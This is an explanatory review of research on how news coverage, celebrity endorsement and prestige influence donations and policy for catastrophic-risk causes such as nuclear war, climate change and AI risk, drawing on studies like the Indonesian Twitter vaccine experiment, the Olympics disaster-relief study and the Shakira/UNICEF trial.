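# Publicity, celebrity endorsement and prestige in catastrophic-risk causes: effects on funding and policy

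## What do salience, endorsement and prestige mean, and how could they move money and policy?

Campaigns about catastrophic risk try to get governments and donors to act on disasters that have not happened yet or have only begun. The older subjects are nuclear war and severe climate change, and a newer one is AI existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Hardly anyone has direct experience of these dangers, so people learn about them from news reports, films, scientists and admired public figures. Campaigners therefore focus much of their effort on those sources.

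It is harder than it seems to tell whether promoting a cause works, because attention can rise without changing opinion, opinion can shift without bringing in donations, and a cause can raise a lot of money without getting a law passed.

### The terms

Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds when nobody prompts them, regardless of which side they take. Pollsters usually measure it by asking what the most important problem facing the country is. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, pointed out that the answers reflect both how much people care about an issue and how badly they think it is going. In the simplest version of his model, person *i* attaches a weight *b*ᵢⱼ to issue *j*. The gap |*S*ᵢⱼ − *Q*ⱼ| between what the person wants (*S*) and what policy or conditions are (*Q*) measures how much of a problem the issue is. The person names the issue with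 the largest product, *b*ᵢⱼ × |*S*ᵢⱼ − *Q*ⱼ|. So the share of people naming nuclear war can fall because a recession has arrived, even if everyone cares about nuclear war as much as before.

An endorsement is a public declaration of support for a cause by a person or organisation whose name should influence the audience. An expert statement is an endorsement in the form of a public text, such as an open letter, signed by people with recognised knowledge of the subject.

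A famous endorser brings both an audience (reach) and a name (endorsement), and their effects are hard to separate. *When Celebrities Speak* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019) separated them on Twitter in Indonesia, where 46 celebrities and organisations with 7.8 million followers let the researchers post pro-vaccination messages from their accounts. Sometimes the celebrity's account posted the message as the celebrity's own, and sometimes it retweeted an ordinary user's message. When a follower then retweeted it, people further down the chain could see who had written the message but not who had relayed it in between, so they saw the celebrity's name only in the first case. Messages with the name visible drew 70 percent more likes and retweets, a difference that measures the effect of endorsement separately from reach.

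Prestige is the standing a cause has among people whose approval others seek, so that supporting it brings respect rather than ridicule. The claim that aliens visit the Earth has high salience but low prestige, since nearly everyone has heard it, but for decades an astronomer who took it up could expect jokes from colleagues. Adding iodine to table salt to protect children's brains has high prestige among public health specialists, but hardly anyone else thinks about it. Endorsement can fail to produce salience. A. Trevor Thrall and colleagues found that 62.8 percent of a random sample of celebrities advocated for some cause, but that the average celebrity had far less influence on the news, especially hard news, than people commonly suppose, as reported in *Celebrity adoption of charitable causes oversold* (2008).

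### Three routes to money and policy

Most campaigners think of publicity as working through mass opinion. A film or a run of news stories makes many people care about a cause. Politicians who want their votes respond, and large numbers of people make small donations. Elite cues, which are signals from a politician or other leader that followers use to form their own opinions, also work through mass opinion.

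There is some evidence that this happens with AI. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes work by Schiff (2024) on social media and the US Congress, in which public attention to AI led policymakers' attention, but only when people discussed the economic side of AI. Public discussion of AI ethics had no such influence, although policymakers paid increasing attention to ethics over the period.

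The link from attention to law looks weaker still. Grossmann (2014), in *How policymakers ignore the public's priorities*, drew on 268 scholarly histories of American domestic policy since 1945, which identify 790 significant changes. Government was no more likely to change policy on an issue when the public ranked it as the country's most important problem. For half of the changes, no historian credited public opinion, elections, media coverage or events. Grossmann opens with gun control after the 2012 school shooting at Newtown, when coverage stayed high for unusually long and the proposed bills had overwhelming public support, but little passed. His data cover domestic policy, so the finding is largely untested for arms control treaties, and historians who work from government archives may well overrate what happened inside government. Even so, campaigns that rely on public concern alone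 have a poor record.

In a second route, one official watches the film, or one wealthy donor reads the letter, and acts on it without public opinion having to change. An early experiment by Cook, Tyler and colleagues is consistent with this. *Media and agenda setting* studied a single media event and found that it changed what both the public and government policymakers thought important, but that the change in public opinion did not lead to the developments that followed.

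Prestige is a third route, and it can work without anyone learning anything new. A foundation officer may privately think a danger is real and still not propose a grant, because colleagues would laugh. A young researcher choosing a thesis or a legislator choosing a bill may hold back for the same reason. If respected people take up the cause in public, the risk of embarrassment falls, and people who already half agreed begin to give, research or legislate. Political scientists have noticed something similar in government. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, wrote that a new issue must clear an "initial hurdle of legitimacy" before officials treat it as their business, and that this hurdle disappears once government runs a programme on it. Legitimacy in this sense is narrower than prestige, since plenty of legitimate programmes have no prestige.

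One open letter can work along all three routes at once, but each leaves different evidence. If it works through mass opinion, polls should shift before policy does. If it influences an official directly, that should show up in the official's diary or correspondence. If it works through prestige, there should be a change in who is willing to speak, publish or give, while private beliefs stay roughly constant. The prestige effect is the hardest to observe, since few people record the views they were too embarrassed to voice.

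### Agenda-setting, the attention cycle and the policy window

Agenda-setting is the media's power to influence which issues people and governments think about. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign what they thought the key issues were, regardless of what the candidates were saying. They then compared the answers with how much space and time newspapers, magazines and television gave each issue, and found a correlation of .967 for major news items. To summarize the idea, they quoted Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw noted that the correlation does not prove the effect. Editors might have been following their readers, though this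 is less likely because none of the nine news sources came from Chapel Hill. The public's agenda also differs from the government's. In *A Failure to Communicate*, Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013) name this gap as one of the main divisions between media scholars and policy scholars, who have used "the agenda" to mean different things.

Attention also fades, in a pattern that Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, called the issue-attention cycle. In the first stage, a problem exists but only specialists worry about it. Then a dramatic event causes public alarm, along with confidence that society can soon fix the problem. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest then declines as people grow discouraged or bored, and another issue takes its place. In the last stage, the problem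 gets little attention, with occasional revivals. Downs thought the cycle most likely for problems that directly hurt only a minority, whose causes benefit a majority or a powerful few, and that are not exciting in themselves. A catastrophe that has not happened yet hurts nobody directly, so by this reasoning interest in it should be among the quickest to fade. Its drama may help to hold attention, however. Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide to the theory, quotes Downs's remark that much of the public consumes news "as a form of entertainment", which is one reason to make a film.

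Downs observed, though, that agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually outlive it. Peters and Hogwood tested this on 2,071 foundings, replacements and closures of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. In the policy areas where they could compare, organisational activity was on average 66 percent greater after the peak decade than before it. This result needs caution because the federal government was growing anyway, and for defence and international affairs the "before" period covers only 1933 to 1939. But if the finding holds, a short burst of publicity could have effects for decades, provided somebody founds an institution while it lasts.

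In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon used the idea of a policy window to explain when government is open to a proposal. He described three streams that run separately most of the time: problems that people recognise, solutions that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as elections or the national mood. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe a window as an often fleeting chance to join the three. Crises can open one, but not reliably. Birkland (1998), cited by Signé, found that the effect of a crisis depends on its context, including whether organised groups are ready to use it. A window may close because the crisis passes or, according to the summary of Kingdon in Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, because no single alternative emerges. Later theorists split the window in two, one for getting a proposal onto the agenda and another for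 getting it adopted. Film-makers and celebrities mostly contribute to the problem stream, where they can make a danger vivid, but somebody else has to have a bill or draft treaty ready.

### Why a large audience can yield a small effect

An invented example makes the arithmetic plain; none of its figures come from a study. Suppose that a documentary about a catastrophic risk reaches 10 million people. Of these, 4 percent change their minds in its favour, 25 percent of those still hold the new view six months later, and 1 percent of those who still hold it do something, such as giving money or writing to a legislator. Then

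10,000,000 × 0.04 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 1,000 people.

If each gives $50, the film has raised $50,000.

Doubling any one of the four numbers doubles the result, so a campaign could gain as much from reminding viewers after six months as from reaching 10 million more. Raising one number also tends to lower another, since a wider audience usually includes more people who are only mildly interested. The share persuaded is net of any viewers who turn against the cause, perhaps because they dislike the person promoting it.

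Suppose the makers also hold a private screening for 200 legislative aides and foundation staff. Ten percent are persuaded, half of those still agree six months later, and a fifth of those act, which leaves two people. If one of them steers a $1 million grant, the screening has moved twenty times as much money as the general release. Audience size is therefore a very poor guide to the effect of the direct route.

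The effects of real campaigns also weaken between awareness and action. In the Indonesian experiment, people with more exposure to the tweets were more likely to know the campaign's hashtag and that the vaccines came from domestic producers. Alatas and colleagues found no gain in three other kinds of factual knowledge and no change in respondents' own vaccination decisions. However, few respondents would have had a child due for a vaccine in those months, and the study could have missed a substantial effect on those decisions.

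### Why attribution is hard

If donations to a cause double within a year of a celebrity taking it up, the cause's growing popularity may have attracted the celebrity, rather than the other way around. Celebrities choose when to speak, and Alatas and colleagues note that what people are already discussing influences that choice. They give the example of the Ice Bucket Challenge, in which people filmed themselves to draw attention to Lou Gehrig's disease. Peter Frates, a much less famous man, started it, and celebrities joined later. Their participation may have made it far bigger, but the difference between the months before and after they joined would also include any growth that would have happened without them.

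World events also make it hard to isolate the effect of publicity. Wlezien found that between 1973 and 2000 Americans named foreign affairs as the top problem more often when dislike of Russia was high, and named the economy more often when economic indicators worsened. His measure of dislike peaked in 1980. A film about nuclear war released in the next few years therefore reached an audience that already had reason to be frightened, and a rise in concern afterward could have come from the film, the Cold War or both. Memory adds another bias, because people retell the story of a campaign that preceded a treaty and forget equally star-studded campaigns that no treaty followed.

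### Kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest

To isolate a message's effect, researchers can compare people who encountered it with people who didn't but are otherwise as similar as possible. Some methods come much closer to this than others.

| Kind of evidence | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Field experiment | Assigns a message at random in a real setting and records what people do | Usually covers small, quick actions |
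| Quasi-experiment | Uses differences in exposure that the researcher did not assign, such as where a film was showing | Exposed places may differ in other ways |
| Survey experiment | Shows randomly chosen respondents different messages and compares their answers | Attention is artificial and answers cost nothing |
| Process tracing | Checks each step of a causal claim about one case against diaries, minutes and drafts | Records have gaps, and one case may be unusual |
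| Correlation | Compares coverage or endorsements with polls, gifts or laws | Something else may drive both |
| Participants' recollections | Asks those involved what made the difference | Memory fades, and people flatter their own part |

The order is rough. A good quasi-experiment can provide better evidence than a careless field experiment, and two sound studies may seem to conflict only because they measured different things. *Can Celebrities Set the Agenda?* is a survey experiment in which popular celebrities raised an issue's place on the public agenda. *Are Goodwill Ambassadors Good for Business?*, also a survey experiment, compared celebrity endorsers with non-celebrity experts for UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, and found no significant average effect of the celebrities. Both findings can be right because the first concerns salience and the second mainly willingness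 to give.

This ranking is awkward for the study of catastrophic risk, because researchers can randomise tweets and fundraising letters but not which president watches a film or whether scientists petitioned in the 1980s. For treaties and national laws, the best available evidence is usually process tracing, and claims about what influenced them often rest on the account of someone who was present.

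## Does news coverage change what the public and governments act on?

Editors may be following their readers' interests, as McCombs and Shaw acknowledged. To isolate the effect of coverage, researchers therefore need cases where whether a story appears doesn't depend on how much people already care. One team persuaded journalists to publish at randomly chosen times. Another studied foreign disasters that struck while American television was covering other events, such as the Olympic Games.

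### Randomising the news

*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) reported the experiment on publication dates, which took nearly five years of work with outlets that normally compete. Forty-eight mostly small outlets helped, and 33 took part in the main experiments.

Each experiment began with a broad policy area from a list of 11 that included climate, immigration and abortion. Two to five outlets volunteered to work together, agreed on a narrower subject and wrote their articles much as they normally would. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose one for publishing the articles. In the other week, the outlets published as usual. The researchers compared weeks rather than people because the whole country could read the articles, which left no unexposed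 group for comparison. They ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016.

On the first day, the articles increased Twitter posts about the whole policy area, not just the articles' own subject, by 19.4 percent. Over the week, they produced an average of 13,166 extra posts. King and colleagues report this as 62.7 percent of an average day's posts, which makes the effect look larger than if it is given as 10.4 percent of the week's posts. About 3,287 additional people joined in on the first day, so the increase did not come only from a few enthusiasts posting more. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally, as did men and women.

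The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points toward the position the articles took. Readers who already agreed with an article may have become more likely to say so, and the study can't distinguish this from persuasion. The shift therefore doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

These effects are large for about three extra articles from minor outlets, although a new episode of the television drama *Scandal* set off a burst of posts roughly a hundred times as big. A famous newspaper may have a larger effect. After a *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water, discussion of water quality and related issues rose by more than 300 percent for a day. But this case was not randomised; King and colleagues found it by searching for *Times* stories that broke in quiet periods.

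The articles also had to stay relevant for days or weeks until their assigned date, which ruled out breaking news. The researchers mostly chose weeks they expected to be quiet. A story about a risk might get more attention during a crisis, or might go unnoticed among the other stories. The 11 policy areas did not include nuclear war or AI.

### What readers take from one story

A reader can learn a fact without changing any opinion that depends on it. Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, ran four experiments with about 15,000 readers of Focus Online, a large German news site. Volunteers browsed a lookalike copy of the site that the researchers controlled. Some saw a true news item, such as a report that crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row, while others saw a false version in which crime had risen. The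 researchers asked them three questions as soon as they clicked or scrolled, and afterwards told them what had been false.

Of those who saw the accurate story about crime, 68.5 percent said that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2 percent of those who saw the false one. This 33-point difference is very large for a single news story. When the same text appeared as paid content from an invented outlet called TruthExpress, the difference was still 24 points. Effects on attitudes and policy preferences were close to zero, and the experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap gave similar results.

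The null results are weaker evidence against an effect than they seem, because some of the questions were only loosely related to the story. After reading about crime figures, participants said how safe they felt walking alone after dark and whether the authorities should be allowed to use facial recognition in public places. Someone could learn that crime has fallen and reasonably change neither answer. Other research has found changes in opinion. *Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* reports that unfamiliar local and foreign outlets can influence readers' views about as much as established ones do on the same issues. But most people avoid unfamiliar outlets, which limits their influence more than distrust of their content does. The main advantage of a well-known newspaper to a campaign may therefore be its readership rather than its authority.

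### Disaster relief and the Olympic Games

In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American networks covered the shooting but not the storm. The US ambassador did not declare the storm a disaster, and its victims received no US government relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people, and the ambassador had declared a disaster within two days.

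*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) begins with these storms and then tests whether the pattern holds across 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered about a tenth of the disasters, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance provided relief for 19 percent.

Severe disasters attract both reporters and aid, so comparing covered disasters with ignored ones would exaggerate the influence of news. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used two measures of competing news, neither of which has any obvious connection with how much help people need after a disaster abroad. The first was whether the days after the disaster overlapped with the Olympics. The second, which they call news pressure, was the number of minutes a typical evening broadcast gave to its top three items, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster.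 On the day of the verdict in the O. J. Simpson murder trial, those items took up 16 and a half minutes of a half-hour programme.

A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and about 6 points less likely to receive relief. The researchers also translated such differences into deaths. In their estimates, the probability of relief rises by 0.0442 for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number killed, and falls by 0.0078 for each extra minute of news pressure. News pressure ranged from 4.42 to 14.19 minutes. To have the same chance of relief as a disaster at the quietest time, one at the busiest time must kill more people by a factor of

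exp(0.0078 × (14.19 − 4.42) / 0.0442) ≈ 5.6.

A disaster during the Olympics needs about three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day.

Differences between types of disaster are much larger. The table below, from Eisensee and Strömberg, shows how many deaths would give each type the same chance of network coverage as one death in a volcanic eruption, controlling for country, date and number of people affected.

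| Type of disaster | Share the networks covered | Deaths needed for equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanic eruption | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

The data include only 38 food shortages, so the last figure is only a rough estimate. Still, sudden and spectacular disasters clearly get on television far more easily than slow ones. A disaster in Africa also needs about 45 times as many deaths as one in Europe to have the same chance of coverage. If this pattern extends to disasters that have not yet happened, they would be at a severe disadvantage because there is nothing to film.

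The effect of news coverage on relief decisions depended on the disaster. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake was certain to bring relief regardless of television coverage, while many smaller disasters would not have brought relief even with it. For disasters that reached the news only when little else was happening, coverage raised the chance of relief by roughly 70 percentage points (standard error 25). Across all disasters, the average effect was probably no more than 16 points, so quoting the 70-point figure alone is misleading.

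The decision was also modest. An ambassador could make the declaration, which until 2002 released at most $25,000 immediately, though larger sums could follow. Eisensee and Strömberg could not establish why officials responded. Viewers may have lobbied their representatives, or officials may have wanted favourable publicity or taken a broadcast as a sign that the public cared. Only lobbying requires the public to do anything, so the result is as consistent with coverage influencing officials directly as with it working through public opinion.

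### Do journalists lead or follow?

Politicians may have caused both the American intervention in Somalia in 1992 and the television coverage that people often credit with prompting it. According to a study by Jonathan Mermin, quoted by Eisensee and Strömberg, influential politicians had spoken out about Somalia before television networks decided to cover the crisis. Party leaders could likewise drive both news about climate change and public concern about it.

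This objection doesn't apply to the Twitter results, because the publication week was chosen at random from two and so couldn't have been influenced by a flood or a senator's speech. The Olympics serve a similar purpose for disaster relief, since the Games are scheduled without regard to foreign earthquakes.

The Olympics might affect relief by distracting officials as well as reporters, so Eisensee and Strömberg ran two checks. They left out the Summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, all of which created political issues, and the link between the Games and relief was just as strong. They also left out disasters that coincided with the highest third of news pressure each year, when a war or a scandal might have kept officials busy. The estimated effect of news on relief changed little, although it became much less precise. Distracted officials are therefore unlikely to explain the whole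 effect.

DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared parts of the United States where Fox News, a conservative cable channel, was already available with parts where it had not yet arrived. The places that got the channel first may have differed from the rest, so this evidence is a little weaker than evidence from a random draw.

All three designs show that coverage can influence what the public or governments act on. They don't show how often it does, because the researchers deliberately looked for coverage that was free of its usual causes. Ordinarily, a reporter may well be writing about climate change because a minister has just given a speech on it. A campaign that counts such articles as its own success will overestimate what it achieved.

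### One article and sustained coverage

In the American experiment, the extra discussion had faded to about zero by the sixth day. Most coverage is also brief. Of the foreign disasters that made the network news, 85 percent were covered on only one day.

Brief attention can be enough when the decision is quick. An ambassador's disaster declaration releases the money even if news coverage ends the next day. A treaty or a major law may take years to negotiate, so five days of public discussion will be over long before anyone votes. Campaigners for such measures have to renew attention repeatedly or use a short burst of it to start something lasting.

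Sustained exposure seems to have larger effects on political behaviour. *Does the Media Matter?*, a paper about a field experiment on newspapers, reports that in the Fox News study the channel persuaded between about 5 percent and nearly 30 percent of viewers who were not already voting Republican for president to do so. The range is wide because surveys that ask people whether they watch a channel find a larger audience than viewing diaries do.

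Even the low end looks large beside the near-zero effects on attitudes in Germany, but the two are hard to compare. Fox News differs from a neutral item about crime figures in both its slant and how much of it people watch, and voting is a different outcome from an opinion about facial recognition. Repetition probably explains part of the gap. Measuring how much would require randomising months of coverage of one subject, which editors may be reluctant to do.

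Over very short periods, repeated bad news seems to lead to more coverage rather than fatigue. Eisensee and Strömberg found that the networks were around 7 percent more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent within the previous three days. This result doesn't test for the fatigue over months or years that Downs described.

### From salience to law

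One official can declare a disaster, but passing a law requires a majority vote. Grossmann found no tendency for American governments to change policy on the problem the public ranked first. Comparing American states provides a more specific test, because many legislatures face the same issue but represent different publics.

In *The importance of salience*, Bromley-Trujillo and Poe (2018) examined how the salience of environmental issues influences whether states adopt climate policies. They argue that salience matters as well as which side the public takes. They also distinguish two aspects of public salience, which is sensible because Wlezien warns that one poll answer can mix different things. Cause and effect are harder to separate here than in the relief study. A state whose residents pay close attention to climate change may also have stronger environmental groups and more sympathetic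 legislators, and legislative debate over a climate bill itself creates climate news.

Legislators may also misjudge what their constituents want. *What Drives Politicians to Act on Climate?*, by Pereira, Perez and colleagues, cites Broockman and Skovron (2018), who found that US state legislators systematically misjudged public opinion on issues such as abortion and gun control. It also cites Mildenberger and Tingley (2019) as evidence that elected officials underestimate support for climate action. One likely reason is that opinion has moved quickly. Between 2016 and 2019, the share of Germans who called environmental protection a very important challenge rose from 53 to 68 percent. Another is that well-funded opponents are more vocal than the majority. If so, news coverage could persuade the public without politicians noticing the change.

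Pereira and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell politicians what local people think about climate change. In April 2021 Oxford Net Zero, a research programme at the University of Oxford, invited 5,298 local politicians in six countries to an online seminar about cutting emissions. The researchers randomly varied the invitation, and some versions sent in the United States and Britain included estimates of local public opinion on climate change.

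On average, the estimates did not make officials more interested. In the United States, though, officials who received them showed more interest in the seminar, and more willingness to make a policy commitment, when their constituents were more supportive of climate action. Officials who did not receive the estimates showed no such pattern. The information made these politicians more responsive to local opinion, which helps a cause only where local opinion favours it.

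The invitations also varied in who sent them. Outside the United States, invitations from a climate scientist attracted more interest than those from a fellow politician, but this interest did not lead to policy commitments. Pereira and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and one unsolicited email is a weak test of what a long campaign could do.

Even a politician who understands voters may have little reason to prevent a disaster. Using data on natural disasters, government spending and elections, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparedness. It estimates that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 in future damage. Coverage of a flood therefore encourages officials to fund relief, which already wins votes. Campaigners against nuclear war or dangerous AI are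 asking for prevention, where the electoral reward is much less certain, so coverage alone would probably do less for them than it does for disaster relief.

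## Does a celebrity's endorsement change opinions, behaviour or donations?

Campaigners often hope that a famous supporter will give people a reason to act on a danger they already know about from the news. Two careful experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether this works. In Vietnam, students used less throwaway plastic after a workshop on pollution, but only if a well-known model endorsed the campaign. In the United States, people offered UNICEF no more money when the singer Shakira spoke up for its work than when one of its own officials did.

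### Plastic straws in Vietnam

In *Celebrity endorsement in promoting pro-environmental behavior*, Ho, Nie and colleagues (2022) studied university students in two large dormitory complexes. They chose rooms at random and invited one student from each to a workshop. The control group, about 340 students, took personality tests and planned their careers. A second group of similar size learned about plastic pollution. A third attended the pollution workshop and also saw a video in which a celebrity endorsed the campaign.

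The researchers chose Hoang Thuy as the celebrity, according to the plan they filed in the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of economists' experiments. She had won *Vietnam's Next Top Model* and was about to compete in Miss Universe. In a preliminary survey, over 80 percent of students had heard of her and 44 percent knew about her environmental work. Seventy-one percent thought she would suit a campaign against plastic, and only one student disagreed.

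The plan also describes how the researchers would observe students' behaviour without asking them about it. They paid students in vouchers, which a nearby shop exchanged for milk, a soft drink, a pen and some mints. An assistant at the counter recorded how much plastic each student took, in marks on the voucher that the students would not understand.

Students in the celebrity group used around 29 percent fewer straws and spoons than those in the control group, and the difference was about as large a month later. The workshop without the celebrity had no significant effect. A fourth group saw the celebrity and also made a pledge, but the pledge had no additional effect.

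The 29 percent figure compares the celebrity group with students who heard nothing about plastic, so it measures the combined effect of the workshop and the celebrity. No group saw Hoang Thuy without attending the workshop, so she might have had little effect on her own. The figure also covers only straws and spoons, whereas the registered plan was to count straws and bags. An earlier version, *Celebrity Endorsement in Promoting Pro-Environmental Behavior* (Ho, Nie and colleagues, 2020), reported a reduction of about 25 percent in plastic items.

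### Shakira and the UNICEF official

*Are Goodwill Ambassadors Good for Business?* describes an online experiment with 1,121 US residents in January 2019. Participants read about UNICEF's work on either girls' education or displaced children. They then saw a photograph and short text in which either Shakira, a UNICEF ambassador since 2003, or a UNICEF official stressed the issue's importance. Finally, they divided a hypothetical $100 between themselves and UNICEF.

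Those who read about Shakira gave $37.02 on average, and those who read about the official gave $38.17. The published averages and spreads imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference from about $4.80 less to $2.50 more with Shakira, so she could have raised donations by a small amount but not a large one. She also made no significant difference to whether people wanted to learn more about UNICEF.

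The researchers checked several reasons they might have missed an effect. About 90 percent of the people who saw Shakira could name her afterward, and leaving out the rest did not change the result. Neither did leaving out people who disliked her. The researchers told half the participants that they would pick one person's split at random and carry it out. These participants gave less, but Shakira still made no difference.

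Shakira may have influenced some people more than others. Her effect on giving was about $10 larger among Hispanic participants than among others, though this difference was only weakly significant and only in one version of the analysis. Men gave about $8 less than women when they read about the official, but only about $1.40 less when they read about Shakira. Since the overall average hardly moved, the gap must have narrowed partly because women gave less. The researchers had not planned the comparison by sex, so the result could easily be a coincidence.

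### Why the two results differ

A celebrity may be able to persuade people to refuse a straw, which is free and takes a second, but not to give money to UNICEF. Another difference is that the Vietnamese researchers recorded what people did, while the American researchers mostly recorded what people said they would do. This doesn't explain the conflicting results very well, because people usually promise more than they give, so asking about hypothetical money should have made an effect easier to find.

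Distance is another possible explanation, since the students could see plastic waste around them, whereas UNICEF's appeal concerned children far from most American donors. But Americans give hundreds of millions of dollars to UNICEF each year, and the UNICEF researchers cite British evidence that much the same kinds of people give to causes at home and abroad.

The comparison group probably matters more. In Vietnam the celebrity was compared with no endorser, whereas the American experiment compared Shakira with somebody with obvious expertise, whom participants may have found just as persuasive. She could have raised donations well above what an appeal with no endorser would bring, and the American experiment would not have detected it.

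*How endorser attributes influence conservation communication*, by He and Lee, reports a trial that fits this explanation. It randomly assigned 550 people to one of two similar announcements about China's ban on ivory sales, presented by either the basketball player Yao Ming or a police officer. Viewers found Yao more attractive than the officer, but did not find his announcement more attractive. The officer's announcement improved attitudes toward the ban slightly more, with a Cliff's delta of 0.11. In random pairs of one viewer from each group, the officer's viewer would be the more favourable one 11 percentage points more often than Yao's. Intentions to act did not differ significantly between the groups.

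The campaign group that works with Yao makes much larger claims for him. WildAid's *Yao Ming’s Dedication to Wildlife Is a Slam Dunk* says he helped convince a country of 1.4 billion people to stop buying ivory, and points out that ivory prices were at their lowest a year after the ban took effect. A ban on sales might well lower prices whoever endorsed it. Still, the trial doesn't refute WildAid's claims, because it didn't compare Yao's announcement with no announcement at all. He had also been campaigning for more than a decade, so many people who saw the officer's announcement may already have known Yao's views.

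### Likes, retweets and what people remember

In *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?*, a later version of their Indonesian Twitter study, Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2023) estimated that a visible celebrity name increased likes and retweets by 72 percent. The followers who chose to pass on a celebrity's own messages might have had more responsive audiences, so the researchers made some ordinary participants' accounts retweet messages chosen at random. The estimate in this smaller sample was at least as large, but too imprecise to be statistically significant.

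Direct followers also responded more when the celebrity seemed to be speaking personally. They saw the celebrity's name either way, but tweets the celebrity appeared to have written drew three times as many likes and retweets as ones the celebrity had only passed on. The researchers actually took both kinds from the same collection of 550 tweets, which the health ministry had approved.

Alatas and colleagues use the two results to divide up the celebrity's influence. If a message with no visible celebrity draws *x* responses, they take endorsement alone to raise this to

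*e*^0.544 · *x* ≈ 1.72*x*,

and endorsement together with authorship to raise it to

*e*^1.101 · *x* ≈ 3.01*x*.

Of the responses to a message in the celebrity's own voice, 33 percent would then be due to the message itself, 24 percent to endorsement and 43 percent to authorship. This division is doubtful because the visible celebrity had apparently also written the message in the comparison that produced 1.72, so the figure already includes some of the effect of authorship. The threefold difference among direct followers doesn't depend on this calculation and is much more reliable.

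Citing a medical source reduced retweets by 27 percent. One possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that people share things partly to show their own good judgement, and a message with an official source gives them less chance to do so. A campaign about a technical danger may have to choose between showing its evidence and spreading quickly.

Effects outside Twitter were small. The researchers telephoned 2,441 followers of the participating accounts. Seeing about 15 more campaign tweets over a month raised the chance of knowing the campaign's hashtag by 21 percent, but fewer than 8 percent of people knew it to begin with, so the gain was under two percentage points. The same exposure raised the chance of knowing that Indonesia makes its own vaccines by 4 percent. Alatas and colleagues had reported 12 percent in the 2019 version of the paper, and their estimate for knowing whether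 neighbours had vaccinated recently fell from 23 percent in that version to 5 percent in the later one. People with more exposure also reported more vaccinations among neighbours, friends and relatives, but they may simply have noticed vaccination more after reading about it.

### Votes, charity income and public recognition

The economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore estimated in a 2013 paper that Oprah Winfrey's endorsement brought Barack Obama about a million votes in the 2008 Democratic primary. They measured Winfrey's local following by subscriptions to her magazine and sales of books she had recommended, and found that Obama did better where her following was larger. The same measures did not predict how well he had done in previous elections, which makes it less likely that her followers would have preferred him anyway.

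This is good evidence that a celebrity can get many people to do something that matters, but the effect may not carry over to causes. Many primary voters already planned to vote and had to choose between candidates of the same party with similar policies, so an endorsement from someone they trusted could decide their vote. Someone who has never given money to prevent nuclear war isn't already choosing between similar options.

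The real-world evidence is weaker for charities. Erica Harris and Julie Ruth reported in 2015 that American charities affiliated with a celebrity received more in donations than comparable charities without one. But a charity that is already growing has more to offer a celebrity and more staff to recruit one, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this.

In British surveys by Dan Brockington and Spensor Henson, about two-thirds of respondents could not link any celebrity to any charity on a list of well-known ones. Brockington and Henson argued that celebrities still help charities reach politicians and business leaders, who believe that the public listens to celebrities. If so, a famous supporter could help a cause by getting its staff a meeting with a minister, a benefit that experiments on students or survey panels would not measure.

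### Support for policy, on plastic and on climate

A celebrity who gets people to refuse straws may not make them more likely to support a law. In *Spillover effects of an environmental campaign on policy support*, Nie, Ho and colleagues (2024) surveyed the Vietnamese students again at least three weeks after the workshops about three policies on single-use plastic (a ban in supermarkets, a national ban and a tax). The workshop had raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, or roughly 5 percent. The celebrity did not raise it further (−0.008 standard deviations).

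The workshop changed views on policy but had no significant effect on behaviour. Adding the celebrity did change behaviour, with no visible further effect on views on policy. The estimate of that further effect is imprecise, however. With a standard error of 0.08, she could have shifted views by as much as another 0.15 standard deviations, three-quarters of the workshop's effect.

The researchers also asked about a carbon tax, a meat tax, a congestion charge, and more public investment in renewable energy and public transport. Average support for these was about 0.13 standard deviations lower among students who attended the plastics workshop than in the control group. The gap was clearer for public transport than for the carbon tax. It was about half as large among students who also saw the celebrity, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers did not ask these questions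 before the workshops, so they could compare groups but not track changes in the same students.

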